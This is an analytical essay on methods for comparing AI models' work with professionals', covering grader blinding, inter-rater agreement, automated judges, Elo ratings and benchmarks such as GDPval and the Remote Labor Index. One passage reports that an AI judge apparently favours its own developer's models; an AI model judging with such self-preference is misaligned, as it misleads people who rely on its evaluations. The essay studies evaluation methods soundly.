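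In clinical trials, knowing who received the treatment seems to bias assessors. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* cites studies in which unblinded assessors reported exaggerated effects, and notes that observer bias often favours the experimental treatment. Assessors may favour a new therapy because they hope it works. In a comparison of AI with professionals, the model is in effect the new treatment, but a paralegal or an editor grading its work may hope it does badly. The bias could therefore favour either side, depending on the occupation and even on the individual grader.

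### The same doctors, blinded and unblinded

Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, had the same five physicians rate answers both blinded and unblinded. The physicians worked at Soroka University Medical Center in southern Israel, in fields including internal medicine, paediatrics and obstetric anaesthesia. In the unblinded stage, each physician put five real treatment dilemmas to the AI systems GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence. They could ask each system up to ten questions per dilemma before rating its final answer. This produced 75 ratings.

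In the blinded stage, each physician sent five new dilemmas to the researchers and received four answers to each. Three came from the same AI systems, and a trained researcher wrote the fourth without AI. The physicians knew that one answer was human but not which one. The researchers gave all four a similar layout, length and style.

The physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as reliability and clarity. The 75 AI answers in each stage had a median score of 4.0. The p-value was 0.90, so if the two stages were really alike, a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear about 90% of the time.

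Other things changed along with the blinding, so this doesn't prove that knowing an answer comes from AI makes no difference. The dilemmas were different. (A caption in the paper says they were the same, but its methods and limitations sections both say otherwise.) In the unblinded stage the physicians also questioned the AI themselves, so they could follow up on a vague answer and stop when they were satisfied. In the blinded stage somebody else asked the questions. Bias against AI could have lowered the physicians' unblinded ratings while the chance to ask follow-up questions raised them by about as much.

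The answers do seem to have differed between the two stages. Of the sources that really existed, 99% were relevant to the case in the unblinded stage and 86% in the blinded stage.

The sample was also small. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a point if the ratings varied little, and about half a point if they varied more. Five people gave all the ratings, and their habits as raters could easily hide an effect of that size.

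In the blinded stage, the physicians rated the human answers higher than the AI's for reliability, new information and clarity. But the overall medians were the same, and none of the three differences would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing eight points at once. The paper doesn't report any guesses by the physicians about which answer was human, so it is unclear whether the shared format kept them from recognising it.

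The physicians' satisfaction was also almost unrelated to the quality of the sources. About 65% of the sources that o1 cited did not exist, while OpenEvidence invented none, yet they were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Blinding can't solve this problem, because a grader who doesn't look up the references will miss an invented one no matter who wrote the answer.

### Physicians who knew that AI was involved

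Graders may behave differently if they know that AI wrote one of the answers, even if they don't know which. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) told physicians in the invitation that the survey compared doctors' answers with AI's. The 52 who completed it each ranked unlabelled answers to three questions from r/AskDocs, the forum that Ayers and colleagues used. For each question, one answer came from a doctor on the forum, one from GPT-4 and one from the chatbot Meta AI.

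GPT-4's answer beat the doctor's in 118 of 150 comparisons (79%), almost exactly ChatGPT's share in the 2023 study. Weber and colleagues' graders, who didn't know that AI was involved, also rated GPT-4 above the doctors. So knowing that AI is in the comparison doesn't seem to turn physicians against it, at least for answers to patients.

The survey can't show much more than that. Brooks and colleagues don't report whether respondents guessed which answers were AI's, and physicians who like AI may have been more likely to volunteer. The doctors' answers came last in every region, but 25 of the 52 respondents worked in North America and only one worked in Europe. Physicians with more than 15 years in practice also ranked the doctors' answers last, but there were only nine of them.

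### Rewriting everything in one style

Drug researchers can make treatments look and taste alike so that people don't recognise which is which. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives the example of a flavouring that masks a distinctive taste. The flavouring doesn't interfere with the trial, because the taste isn't what makes the drug work. The equivalent for written work is to put both deliverables into the same style, as the Soroka researchers did, and as Brodeur and colleagues did with plans by AMIE and by clinicians.

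Giving both versions the same layout works well for a list of diagnoses, where only the order and content matter, but badly for the concierge's manual. The club asked for something easy to follow, with professional branding, and a shared layout hides the worse version's faults in both. The graders would then be judging which version contains the better information, when the club wants to know which manual to use. Blinding also limited what the cardiologists saw in the heart trial. The AI could trace every heartbeat in a recording, but the researchers showed them only one, because a busy sonographer would normally trace only one.

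Rewriting may not prevent recognition either. Paraphrasing didn't fool the good detectors in Russell and colleagues' study, although only the AI's articles were paraphrased. If a language model rewrote both deliverables, graders could no longer tell them apart by favourite words and em dashes, but they could still notice that one memo mentions the awkward client from last spring and the other makes only general points. The rewriting model might also drop a caveat or tidy up a muddled argument, and the graders would then be judging its work as well.

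In a more limited edit, researchers could remove only what the client wouldn't care about, such as Grok's references to itself and a chatbot's offer of further help, as Weber and colleagues did with doctors' titles. The black squares would stay, because a client would see them too. For the remaining cues, researchers could have some graders compare the original deliverables and others compare rewritten ones. If the model won 60% of the original comparisons and 50% of the rewritten ones, presentation and recognition together would account for the ten-point difference, provided the rewriting hadn't changed the content. Researchers could then randomly assign author labels to the rewritten versions to measure how much graders' beliefs about the author matter.

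## How reliable are the graders, and can automated judges replace them?

Two experts who judge the same deliverable in GDPval agree about 71% of the time, partly by chance. OpenAI's automated judge agrees with experts about 66% of the time, but a judge that always chose the professional's work would probably have agreed with them at least as often. Automated judges are useful for ranking models against one another, but they can't yet show how models compare with professionals.

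### How often two experts agree

*GDPval* scores a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human one, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H<sub>1</sub> and H<sub>2</sub>:

agreement = average of 1 − |H<sub>1</sub> − H<sub>2</sub>|

Two graders score 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they pick opposite sides, and 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other picks a side. The researchers averaged these scores over every pair of graders who had judged the same deliverable, then over all the deliverables, and found an average agreement of 70.8%.

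Graders who never opened the files would also agree sometimes. Suppose a model wins 40% of its comparisons, ties 10% and loses 50%, and two graders hand out verdicts at random in those proportions. They pick opposite sides 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 40% of the time. Exactly one of them calls a tie 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of the time, which costs half as much, or 9 points. Their agreement is therefore 100% − 40% − 9% = 51%. The real graders covered this much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

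(70.8 − 51) / (100 − 51) = 0.40

Statisticians call this kind of figure a kappa. GDPval describes Cohen's kappa and similar measures as "less directly applicable" because its verdicts are ordered scores. But kappa has standard versions for ordered scores, and reporting one would have made the 70.8% much easier to interpret.

Chance agreement is much higher when a model nearly always loses, because two careless graders will both usually write "loss". It is also higher when a model nearly always wins. The table assumes that the other 2025 models tied as often as GPT-5, and that GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2 Pro. The last column shows how often graders with a kappa of 0.4 would agree.

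| Model | Wins / ties / losses | Agreement by chance | Agreement with a kappa of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 / 3 / 88 | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 36 / 3 / 61 | 53% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44 / 3 / 52 | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 50 / 21 / 29 | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 / 14 / 15 | 67% | 80% |

Equally skilled graders would therefore appear far more reliable on GPT-4o's work than on Claude's. GDPval did find higher agreement for weaker models, and attributes it to their work being easier to distinguish from a professional's and less likely to win.

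The mix of models also affects the overall figure. For GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, chance agreement averages about 60%. At that level of chance agreement, an observed agreement of 70.8% gives a kappa of only 0.27. This estimate is rough because it leaves out Gemini and Grok, but 0.40 is probably too high.

### Mistakes or differences of taste

Graders can disagree without either being wrong, like the two concierges who want different things from a manual. Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, but differences of taste are part of what the win rate measures. If 60% of concierges prefer the model's manual, 60% is the correct win rate, although a particular club can't infer from it which manual its own manager would choose.

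Researchers could separate lasting differences between graders from carelessness or indecision by giving graders the same pair again a month later. If graders repeated their own verdicts 90% of the time but agreed with one another only 71% of the time, most of the disagreement would come from lasting differences. If they repeated their own verdicts only 71% of the time, carelessness or indecision could explain all of it. *GDPval* gives no figure for how often graders repeat their own verdicts.

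The agreement rate also doesn't show whether graders are divided on every pair of deliverables or only on some. Leaving ties aside, agreement would be 71% if practitioners split 82 to 18 on every pair, but also if they were unanimous on 42% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. A large enough panel would find a clear favourite in every pair in the first case, but in only 42% of pairs in the second. Even three graders per deliverable can't distinguish these cases, because all three would agree on about 56% of deliverables in both.

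### The translation dispute

Graders can also agree with one another because they all miss the same thing. Machine translation researchers learned this in 2018, after Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), bilingual crowd workers scored translations one sentence at a time, and the system's scores did not differ significantly from the human translators' scores.

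Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations as single sentences and as whole articles. When the translators judged only whether the meaning was right, they chose the machine's version of single sentences 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference that could be chance. With whole articles, they chose the human's version 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. A sentence can be good on its own but call a company by a different name than the previous sentence did. For fluency, the translators preferred the human version of both sentences and articles.

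Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that part of the Chinese test material had been translated from English, which made it easier for the machine to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, graders rated the human translations higher than the machine's, and professional translators saw a wider gap than other graders did.

The systems in that dispute are long out of date, but the reason for the changed verdict is still relevant. The verdict on the same human and machine translations changed because different graders saw more of the text. In 2019 WMT, the field's main annual competition, began showing graders sentences in the context of the whole document.

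GDPval has neither of these faults, because its graders work in the occupation and see complete files. Public votes on chat answers are closer to Microsoft's original test, as are comparisons in which experts spend five minutes on each pair.

### Do graders reward appearance?

OpenAI's researchers raised GPT-5's win rate by five points with a formatting prompt and other changes. Some of that gain may have come from better content rather than from graders rewarding a tidier document, because the prompt also told the model to check its work for correctness, match each part of the deliverable to the instructions, and keep its covering message to four sentences. Most of the PowerPoint files still had bad formatting errors, though, so fixing all the errors might have raised the win rate further.

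In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 was ahead. Plain text has almost no layout to judge, so this is another hint that the look of Claude's files helped it win comparisons. But GDPval notes that the plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, so GPT-5 may have been better at those jobs.

The evidence on length is better controlled, but mixed. Cutting OpenScholar's answers to the length of the experts' answers barely changed how often OpenScholar won or tied, while the law professors tended to prefer longer answers even though the models' target length was about 90 words. No comparable experiment on GDPval isolates the effect of layout. Researchers could run one cheaply by spoiling only the column widths and fonts in a professional's spreadsheet, then asking graders to compare it again with the model's original deliverable.

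*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) offers some reassurance about comparisons in general. It used questions with known answers to rank models both by accuracy and by pairwise comparison. The two rankings agreed strongly, which they would not have done if style usually mattered more than substance.

However, that result concerns only the order of the models, and a method can rank models correctly but misjudge whether they match professionals. Suppose graders' fondness for neat headings adds ten percentage points to every model's win rate against professionals. The order stays the same, but a model whose win rate should be 45% scores 55% and appears to outperform the professionals.

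#### Errors that experts miss

Experts penalize errors they notice. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the legal AI company Harvey ran preference studies in which human experts chose between pairs of thorough responses. The experts named hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported claims, as a main reason for their choices. In Artificial Analysis' current version of Harvey's benchmark, a deliverable with even one serious hallucination earns no credit for the task.

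How many errors go unnoticed is harder to say. The physicians who were no less satisfied with a system that invented most of its sources show that the number can be large. A controlled test would plant the errors. Researchers could change one important figure in a professional's valuation and have bankers compare the altered version with the original. If a banker either spots the error or guesses, and the share who spot it is d, then:

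share choosing the correct version = d + (1 − d) / 2

If 70% of bankers chose the correct version, only 40% would have found the error, and the other 30% would have guessed correctly. Running the same test on a GDPval task would show how much of a win rate depends on what graders can see at a glance.

### OpenAI's automated judge

OpenAI built its automated judge on GPT-5 at the high reasoning setting, and the researchers measured its agreement with experts using the same formula. Agreement averaged 65.7% over three runs, which they describe as within 5% of the experts' agreement with one another.

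Correcting for chance widens the gap. If chance agreement is 51%, the judge has a kappa of 0.30 and the experts have 0.40. If it is 60%, the kappas are 0.14 and 0.27. The judge's agreement beyond chance is therefore between half and three quarters of the experts', assuming it assigns wins, ties and losses in about the same proportions as they do.

A high raw agreement rate doesn't show that a judge is useful. GPT-4o lost 87.5% of its comparisons, so a judge that always chose the professional would agree with the experts on at least 87.5% of them. Over the five models for which chance agreement averages 60%, this judge would average at least 67%, slightly more than OpenAI's judge, although the comparison isn't exact because OpenAI's figure also covers other models. Yet it would give every model a win rate of zero, so its results couldn't be used to compare models.

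The automated judge is least reliable on capable OpenAI models. This is partly because close contests are harder to judge, and experts also agree less about strong models. But the judge's agreement with experts comes closest to experts' agreement with each other on other companies' models, which suggests that it is particularly unreliable on OpenAI's. The researchers connect this with evidence that models often favour their own answers. GPT-5's results on the low reasoning setting fit that explanation, since the judge scored it much higher than experts did, though different tools may explain some of the difference.

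OpenAI marks 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable by the automated judge. The judge has no internet access, so it can't assess a task that involves finding music online. It can run only Python, which rules out three software tasks, and it handles sounds other than speech poorly. It also lacks some fonts, so a professional's document may look worse to the judge than it did on the professional's own computer. OpenAI calls the judge experimental and still recommends human experts for grading.

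### GDPval-AA and its Elo ratings

Artificial Analysis' version of the test, GDPval-AA, uses the same 220 tasks but leaves out the professionals. Version 2.1 works as follows.

1. Every model does each task once in the same software, with web search, a place to run code and up to 250 turns.
2. The program picks a task and two models' submissions, and labels them A and B at random.
3. One of three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, reads the request and all the files and says which submission is better. Gemini handles every task with audio or video.
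4. After an initial round that spreads the comparisons evenly, the program mostly matches models with similar ratings, since those contests are the most informative.
5. A statistical model turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, counting a tie as half a win and allowing for differences in how reliable the judges are.

The formula for model A's expected share of wins against model B is:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

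Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 and rates every other model relative to it. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, so judges should prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change that prediction. Therefore, only comparisons with accountants' work could show whether a model rated 1,866 is far better than any accountant or slightly worse.

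Version 2 may have included such comparisons. *GDPval-AA v2* (systems-analysis.ru) and *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (Blockchain.News, 2026) both report that in June 2026 Artificial Analysis set the scale so that professionals' deliverables were worth about 1,000 points. The Blockchain.News article also reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, objected to the reliance on AI judges and found it unclear where the human rating came from. Neither site is a strong source, and Artificial Analysis' account of version 2.1 describes only comparisons between models.

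If the professionals' rating of 1,000 was right, it allows a rough check on the AI judges. In July, OpenAI quoted a rating of 1,493.7 for GPT-5.5, presumably from version 2. That implies an expected share of about 94% against professionals. OpenAI's figure from its own graders is 84.9%, even with every tie counted as a win. The settings may have differed, and the 94% may depend largely on chains of comparisons between models. Still, AI judges seem to have rated GPT-5.5's work more highly, relative to professionals' work, than OpenAI's graders did.

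AI judges may also weigh presentation heavily. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the model tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's overall index but scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On AA-Briefcase, which tests longer business projects and rates analysis and presentation separately, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on analysis but worse on presentation. A judge that gave most weight to analysis would presumably have preferred Astra on GDPval-AA too. But Astra took only 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have scored lower because it did less work. The gap is small in any case, since a 45-point lead means judges should prefer GPT-5.6 Sol about 56% of the time.

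Artificial Analysis has since removed GDPval-AA from its overall index, but developers still use it to measure progress. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on worked examples of more than 100,000 constructed office tasks, and its GDPval-AA rating rose from 879 to 1,565. By the Elo formula, judges should prefer the trained version to the original about 98% of the time. An improvement that large is hard to explain by headings and fonts, but it doesn't show whether a practising accountant would accept the work.

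### What a judge's verdicts are worth

The newest check of an automated judge against experts covered only 32 comparisons. Zeinali and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare GLM 5.2's work with professionals' work, then had experts review a random sample of those comparisons without knowing which work was GLM 5.2's. The experts and Gemini agreed on whether GLM 5.2 had lost in 23 of the 32 comparisons (71.9%).

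This agreement rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 65.7%, because Zeinali and colleagues combined wins and ties, which removes one way to disagree. With only 32 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The judge rated GLM 5.2 as winning or tying about 58% of the time. If the experts did so equally often, chance alone would produce 51% agreement, which is only slightly below the low end of that range. GLM 5.2 was also the only model tested, and Google didn't make it, so the results can't show whether Gemini, the judge, would favour Google's own models.

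Zeinali and colleagues also had two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, judge GLM 5.2's work. Any two of the three judges gave exactly the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one judge's quirks. But models trained on similar text may share biases, just as Microsoft's crowd workers shared a blind spot, so agreement among them can't substitute for agreement with an expert.

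A panel of judge models from different companies should reduce favouritism towards any one company's models. When Artificial Analysis checked the three judges it uses for Harvey's legal tasks, it found minimal bias towards their own model families. But those judges mark work against a written rubric, which leaves less room for taste than an open choice between two documents.

An automated judge can reduce the amount of expert grading a study needs. Suppose experts grade 200 comparisons and the judge grades those 200 and thousands more. Researchers can use the 200 to see how the judge differs from the experts, then correct its score on the rest. This helps more when the two sets of verdicts are more closely correlated. For Zeinali and colleagues' judge, the correlation would be about 0.42 if the experts also gave GLM 5.2 a win or tie 58% of the time. Even an unlimited number of the judge's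 verdicts would then reduce the variance of the estimate by only 18% (0.42<sup>2</sup>), giving researchers the precision of about 243 expert verdicts instead of 200.

The judge would have to agree with the experts about 86% of the time to be as useful as doubling the number of expert verdicts. That may be impossible while experts agree with one another only 71% of the time. If experts split 82 to 18 on every pair, even a judge that always picked the work most of them preferred would agree with a single expert only 82% of the time.

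## How does the choice of tasks shape the win rate?

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, which also compares a model's work with a professional's, evaluators accepted its work on only 6.3% of projects. Most of that gap comes from the difference in tasks. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index has more animation, 3D models and other multimedia work. Both tests leave out much of what people do at work, so neither figure measures the share of a profession's work that AI can do.

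### What GDPval leaves out

OpenAI chose mainly digital occupations, which excludes plumbers and surgeons. Within the 44 it selected, *GDPval* also excludes manual work and any task that depends on personal data, proprietary software, communication between people or extensive tacit knowledge (unwritten know-how).

The golf-club concierge's manual passes these filters, but much of the concierge's other work would not. Showing a family to their villa is physical work. Entering their booking requires the club's own reservation system, and their card details are personal data. Getting housekeeping to have a villa ready by noon takes a phone call and some persuasion. Knowing which owner dislikes the room beside the pool pump is tacit knowledge.

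The 220 GDPval tasks in the gold subset involve only 14% of the specific tasks that O\*NET lists. So small a set could not include much of the list, and some O\*NET tasks take up far more of a working week than others, so the 14% doesn't measure the share of work involved. But the gold subset offers no direct evidence about the other 86% of listed tasks.

Graders rated 89% of the gold tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. They rated 8% as underspecified and 3% as overspecified. The researchers concede that real workers often have to find out what the task is before they can start. The ratings can be consistent with this, because the graders saw each request after its writer had decided what it should contain.

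Some tasks have also become easier over time. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of GDPval's published tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is to write an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model working today can look up what happened, but the professional who wrote the human deliverable presumably couldn't. If hindsight turned every such task from a loss into a win, a newer model's win rate would rise by about five percentage points without the model being any better at the job.

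### How much scores varied within GDPval

An overall win rate is an average over different kinds of task. If kind *k* makes up a share s<sub>k</sub> of the comparisons and the model's win rate on it is w<sub>k</sub>, then:

overall win rate = Σ s<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>

The overall win rate depends on the share of each type of task, which the researchers choose. Suppose a model wins 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks and 48% on slide decks. An even mix of the two gives an overall win rate of 31%. If nine in ten tasks are slide decks, the rate rises to 45%, and if nine in ten are plain text, it falls to 17%.

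Win rates differed by file type in the 2025 results. On plain-text tasks, even the best model, GPT-5, had a low win rate, which is surprising because chatbots were built to produce plain text. But these tasks come from different occupations than the others, so the format may not be the cause.

Length mattered too, and win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours. GDPval counts every task equally, however long it is, so a two-hour email counts as much as a 20-hour engineering study. Suppose a model wins 60% of the time on two-hour tasks and 30% on 20-hour tasks, with equal numbers of each. Its win rate is 45%. Weighted by the hours of work that the tasks represent, it is:

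(2 × 60% + 20 × 30%) / 22 = 33%

An employer who wants to know how much of the team's time a model could cover should care more about the second figure.

Scores also varied widely by sector and occupation, but these breakdowns are based on few tasks. A sector with five occupations has 25 gold tasks and 225 comparisons per model. Because verdicts on the same task tend to agree, the margin of error is roughly 12 to 15 points, so a ten-point difference between two sectors could easily be due to chance.

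### What happened when the instructions got shorter

OpenAI's researchers tested how much GPT-5 depended on clear instructions by shortening the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter requests left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and what the finished work should look like. Expert graders judged the results, and *GDPval* reports that GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

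The size of the drop is hard to relate to the headline results, because the experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset. The test was also harsh, because GPT-5 couldn't ask questions, which is the first thing most people would do with a vague request. Its work was presumably compared with the same human deliverable as before, made by the person who wrote the task and so knew everything the short version left out. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 needed the context, but not that it copes with vagueness worse than people do. To test that, the researchers would have to give another professional the same short request.

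### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, a month after GDPval. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork for an average of $41 each, with the brief and any files needed to do the job. They added some work from elsewhere on the internet, with permission. After filtering, they had 240 projects, and they keep 230 of them private so that models can't train on them.

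For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another project was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but half took 11.5 hours or less and half cost $200 or less.

The main measure is the *automation rate*, the share of projects on which the model's work passes. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. They know which deliverable is the human one. An evaluator passes the model's work if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. If the professional's work has small flaws, evaluators must accept similar flaws in the model's.

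At launch, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 succeeded on four. Many failures were obvious even to a non-expert. One video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and in one set of renderings the house looked different between views. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted, empty or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete.

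Manus also did better on cheaper projects. It completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the set's value, or $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 that clients paid.

The 94.4% agreement between evaluators that *Remote Labor Index* cites as evidence of reliability means little, because nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. In a better check, two of the researchers judged 50 randomly chosen projects themselves and found no case where evaluators had wrongly preferred the human work. With so few projects, the true share of such mistakes could still be as high as 5.8%. That would be a small error in most studies, but here it would raise Manus's pass rate from 2.5% to about 8%.

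Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1% for Fable 5, but Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also listed 15.8% in late July 2026.

The set-up improved along with the models. At launch, a session normally ended after an hour and a project could cost no more than $30 in computing. Models now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The limit is now $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose computing costs more. The better set-up probably explains only part of the rise. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only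 about 4% even though it already had more software and much more time than models had at launch.

### Why the same model can score 85% and 6%

The Index's original 2.5% is from October 2025 and GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval is from April 2026, so the difference in dates could explain some of the gap. But nearly all of the gap remains when the same model takes both tests.

| Model | GDPval, wins plus ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
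|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The settings differ somewhat. For example, GPT-5.2's automation rate of 2.5% comes from a run at medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI used a higher setting for GDPval. Still, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the GDPval score rose by 46 points and the automation rate by less than five points.

The acceptance standard doesn't explain much either. Both measures test whether the model's work is at least as good as the professional's, and Epoch AI treats them as directly comparable. The Index may be more lenient in one way, since a model can pass with slightly less polished work if a client would still accept it. But it is stricter in others, because its evaluators know which work is the model's and are trained on the typical faults of AI work. The researchers also rechecked every pass at launch, but only a sample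 of the fails.

Grading errors could account for some of the difference, because random mistakes pull a score towards 50%, and the Index's majority vote removes many of them. GPT-5.5 couldn't have reached 84.9% on GDPval if graders had reversed more than about 15% of verdicts at random. At that rate, a true score of 6.3% would appear as about 20%, leaving about 65 points of the difference unexplained. The 20% is a high estimate, since few graders would mistake a corrupted file for a finished one.

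On paper, the freelancers were also easier to beat than GDPval's professionals, who had 14 years of experience on average. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, a little over a year of full-time work, and had earned about $10 an hour there, though they may have had long careers elsewhere.

The remaining explanation is the work itself. Its length doesn't seem to be the reason, even though the average project takes four times as long as the average GDPval task. When the Center for AI Safety sorted projects by how long they had taken a person, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models still fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours.

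The Windfall Trust newsletter's *Brief #1* attributes the difference between the two tests to the content and context of their tasks. Epoch AI describes both tests as giving the model everything it needs and nothing else, which leaves content as the explanation. Most of the Index's projects require a model to make something and then check it by looking at it, listening to it or playing it, and the evaluators' comments suggest that models are bad at checking. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a handsome picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen.

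The Index also excludes content writing and related categories, because AI could already complete many of those projects and they would have added little information. That is sensible in a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the score. If writing made up a tenth of freelance projects and models could do 80% of it, including it would raise the original 2.5% to about 10%. The Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so 15.8% isn't the share of freelance work that AI can do. Similarly, 84.9% isn't the share of office work it can do.

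### Leaving the model to find its own way

Office workers rarely get a folder containing exactly the files they need, and APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, reproduces this problem. Its 480 tasks come from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and the model has to work in a file system that also holds duplicates, half-finished drafts and papers from unrelated projects. In February 2026 the best score was 30%, according to Epoch AI, although the tasks take a professional only about two hours. The disorganized files don't fully explain the low score, because Mercor also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Epoch AI suspects that clumsy tools held the models back.

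In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis launched a harder test still, for AI agents, which work through a job in many steps and decide for themselves what to look up and which tools to use. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for current models because it dates from before agents were common. The test's website, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, lists 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law, built with 14 specialist data companies. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score, 12.0%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%.

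These scores reflect how well models solve the tasks and are not win rates. The leaderboard has no entry for professionals, so readers can't tell from it whether a good banker would score 90% or 15%.

Some models also lost points because safety classifiers (filters that block requests that look dangerous) sometimes blocked tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI behave as intended). Kan and colleagues say this lowered the overall scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and they also publish a ranking without those fields. If all 11 fields count equally, excluding these three would raise Opus 5.5's average to at most 16.5%, which is what it would be if the model scored nothing in them.

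Kan and colleagues also evidently aimed for tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, since they describe how hard such tasks are to write in finance or cybersecurity. Almost every model scored exactly zero on their finance and law tasks. On GDPval's five legal tasks, by contrast, an automated judge gave the less capable GLM 5.2 a win or a tie 60% of the time. Neither result shows how much of a law firm's work AI can do.

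GDPx also rejects sampling work by its share of GDP. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models pay for themselves, so they skip government, real estate and insurance. This makes sense for an investor or someone choosing a model for chip design, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how AI compares with professionals in GDPval's 44 occupations, where most of the work is more ordinary.

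### In defence of clear instructions

Clear instructions help ensure that the professional and the model do the same task. If the golf club had asked only for "something on hale club bookings", the professional might have written a one-page checklist and the model a 20-page training manual. Graders would then be choosing between two guesses about what the club wanted, and the quality of the work might hardly matter. Clear instructions also give every model the same job, so researchers can compare this year's score with last year's.

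A vague task can also be hard because the information a worker needs is unavailable, in which case failure isn't evidence of low skill. Kan and colleagues, who are critical of GDPval, argue that many popular tests are difficult because their tasks are unfair.

People do get clear instructions at work. Epoch AI thinks self-contained briefs are fairly realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's business. One retail executive who took part in GDPval said the tasks "mirrored the work I performed regularly". OpenAI selected that comment, but the 89% rating from graders also suggests that the tasks resemble real work.

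This defence holds for the part of a job that begins once someone has written the brief, but writing the brief is also work. The concierge's request came with a Word file listing every reservation step, and whoever compiled that list had probably done much of the thinking. A manager who hands tasks to a model also has to write a brief, and any estimate of time saved should account for the time that takes.

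### From tasks to jobs

GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% supports the fairly specific claim that when an experienced professional fully specifies a digital task and supplies the files, other professionals will usually judge the model's version at least as good as the professional's own. That is very useful to know for someone who has many such tasks.

The gold subset touches only 14% of the tasks on O\*NET's list, so the win rate is far from a measure of whole jobs. If the 84.9% is treated as the share of those tasks that a model can do to a professional's standard, its share of the whole list could be anywhere from 12% (if it failed at every other task) to 98% (if it succeeded at all of them). The true share is surely well inside that range, since experts chose the sampled tasks to be typical, but the win rate doesn't determine where.

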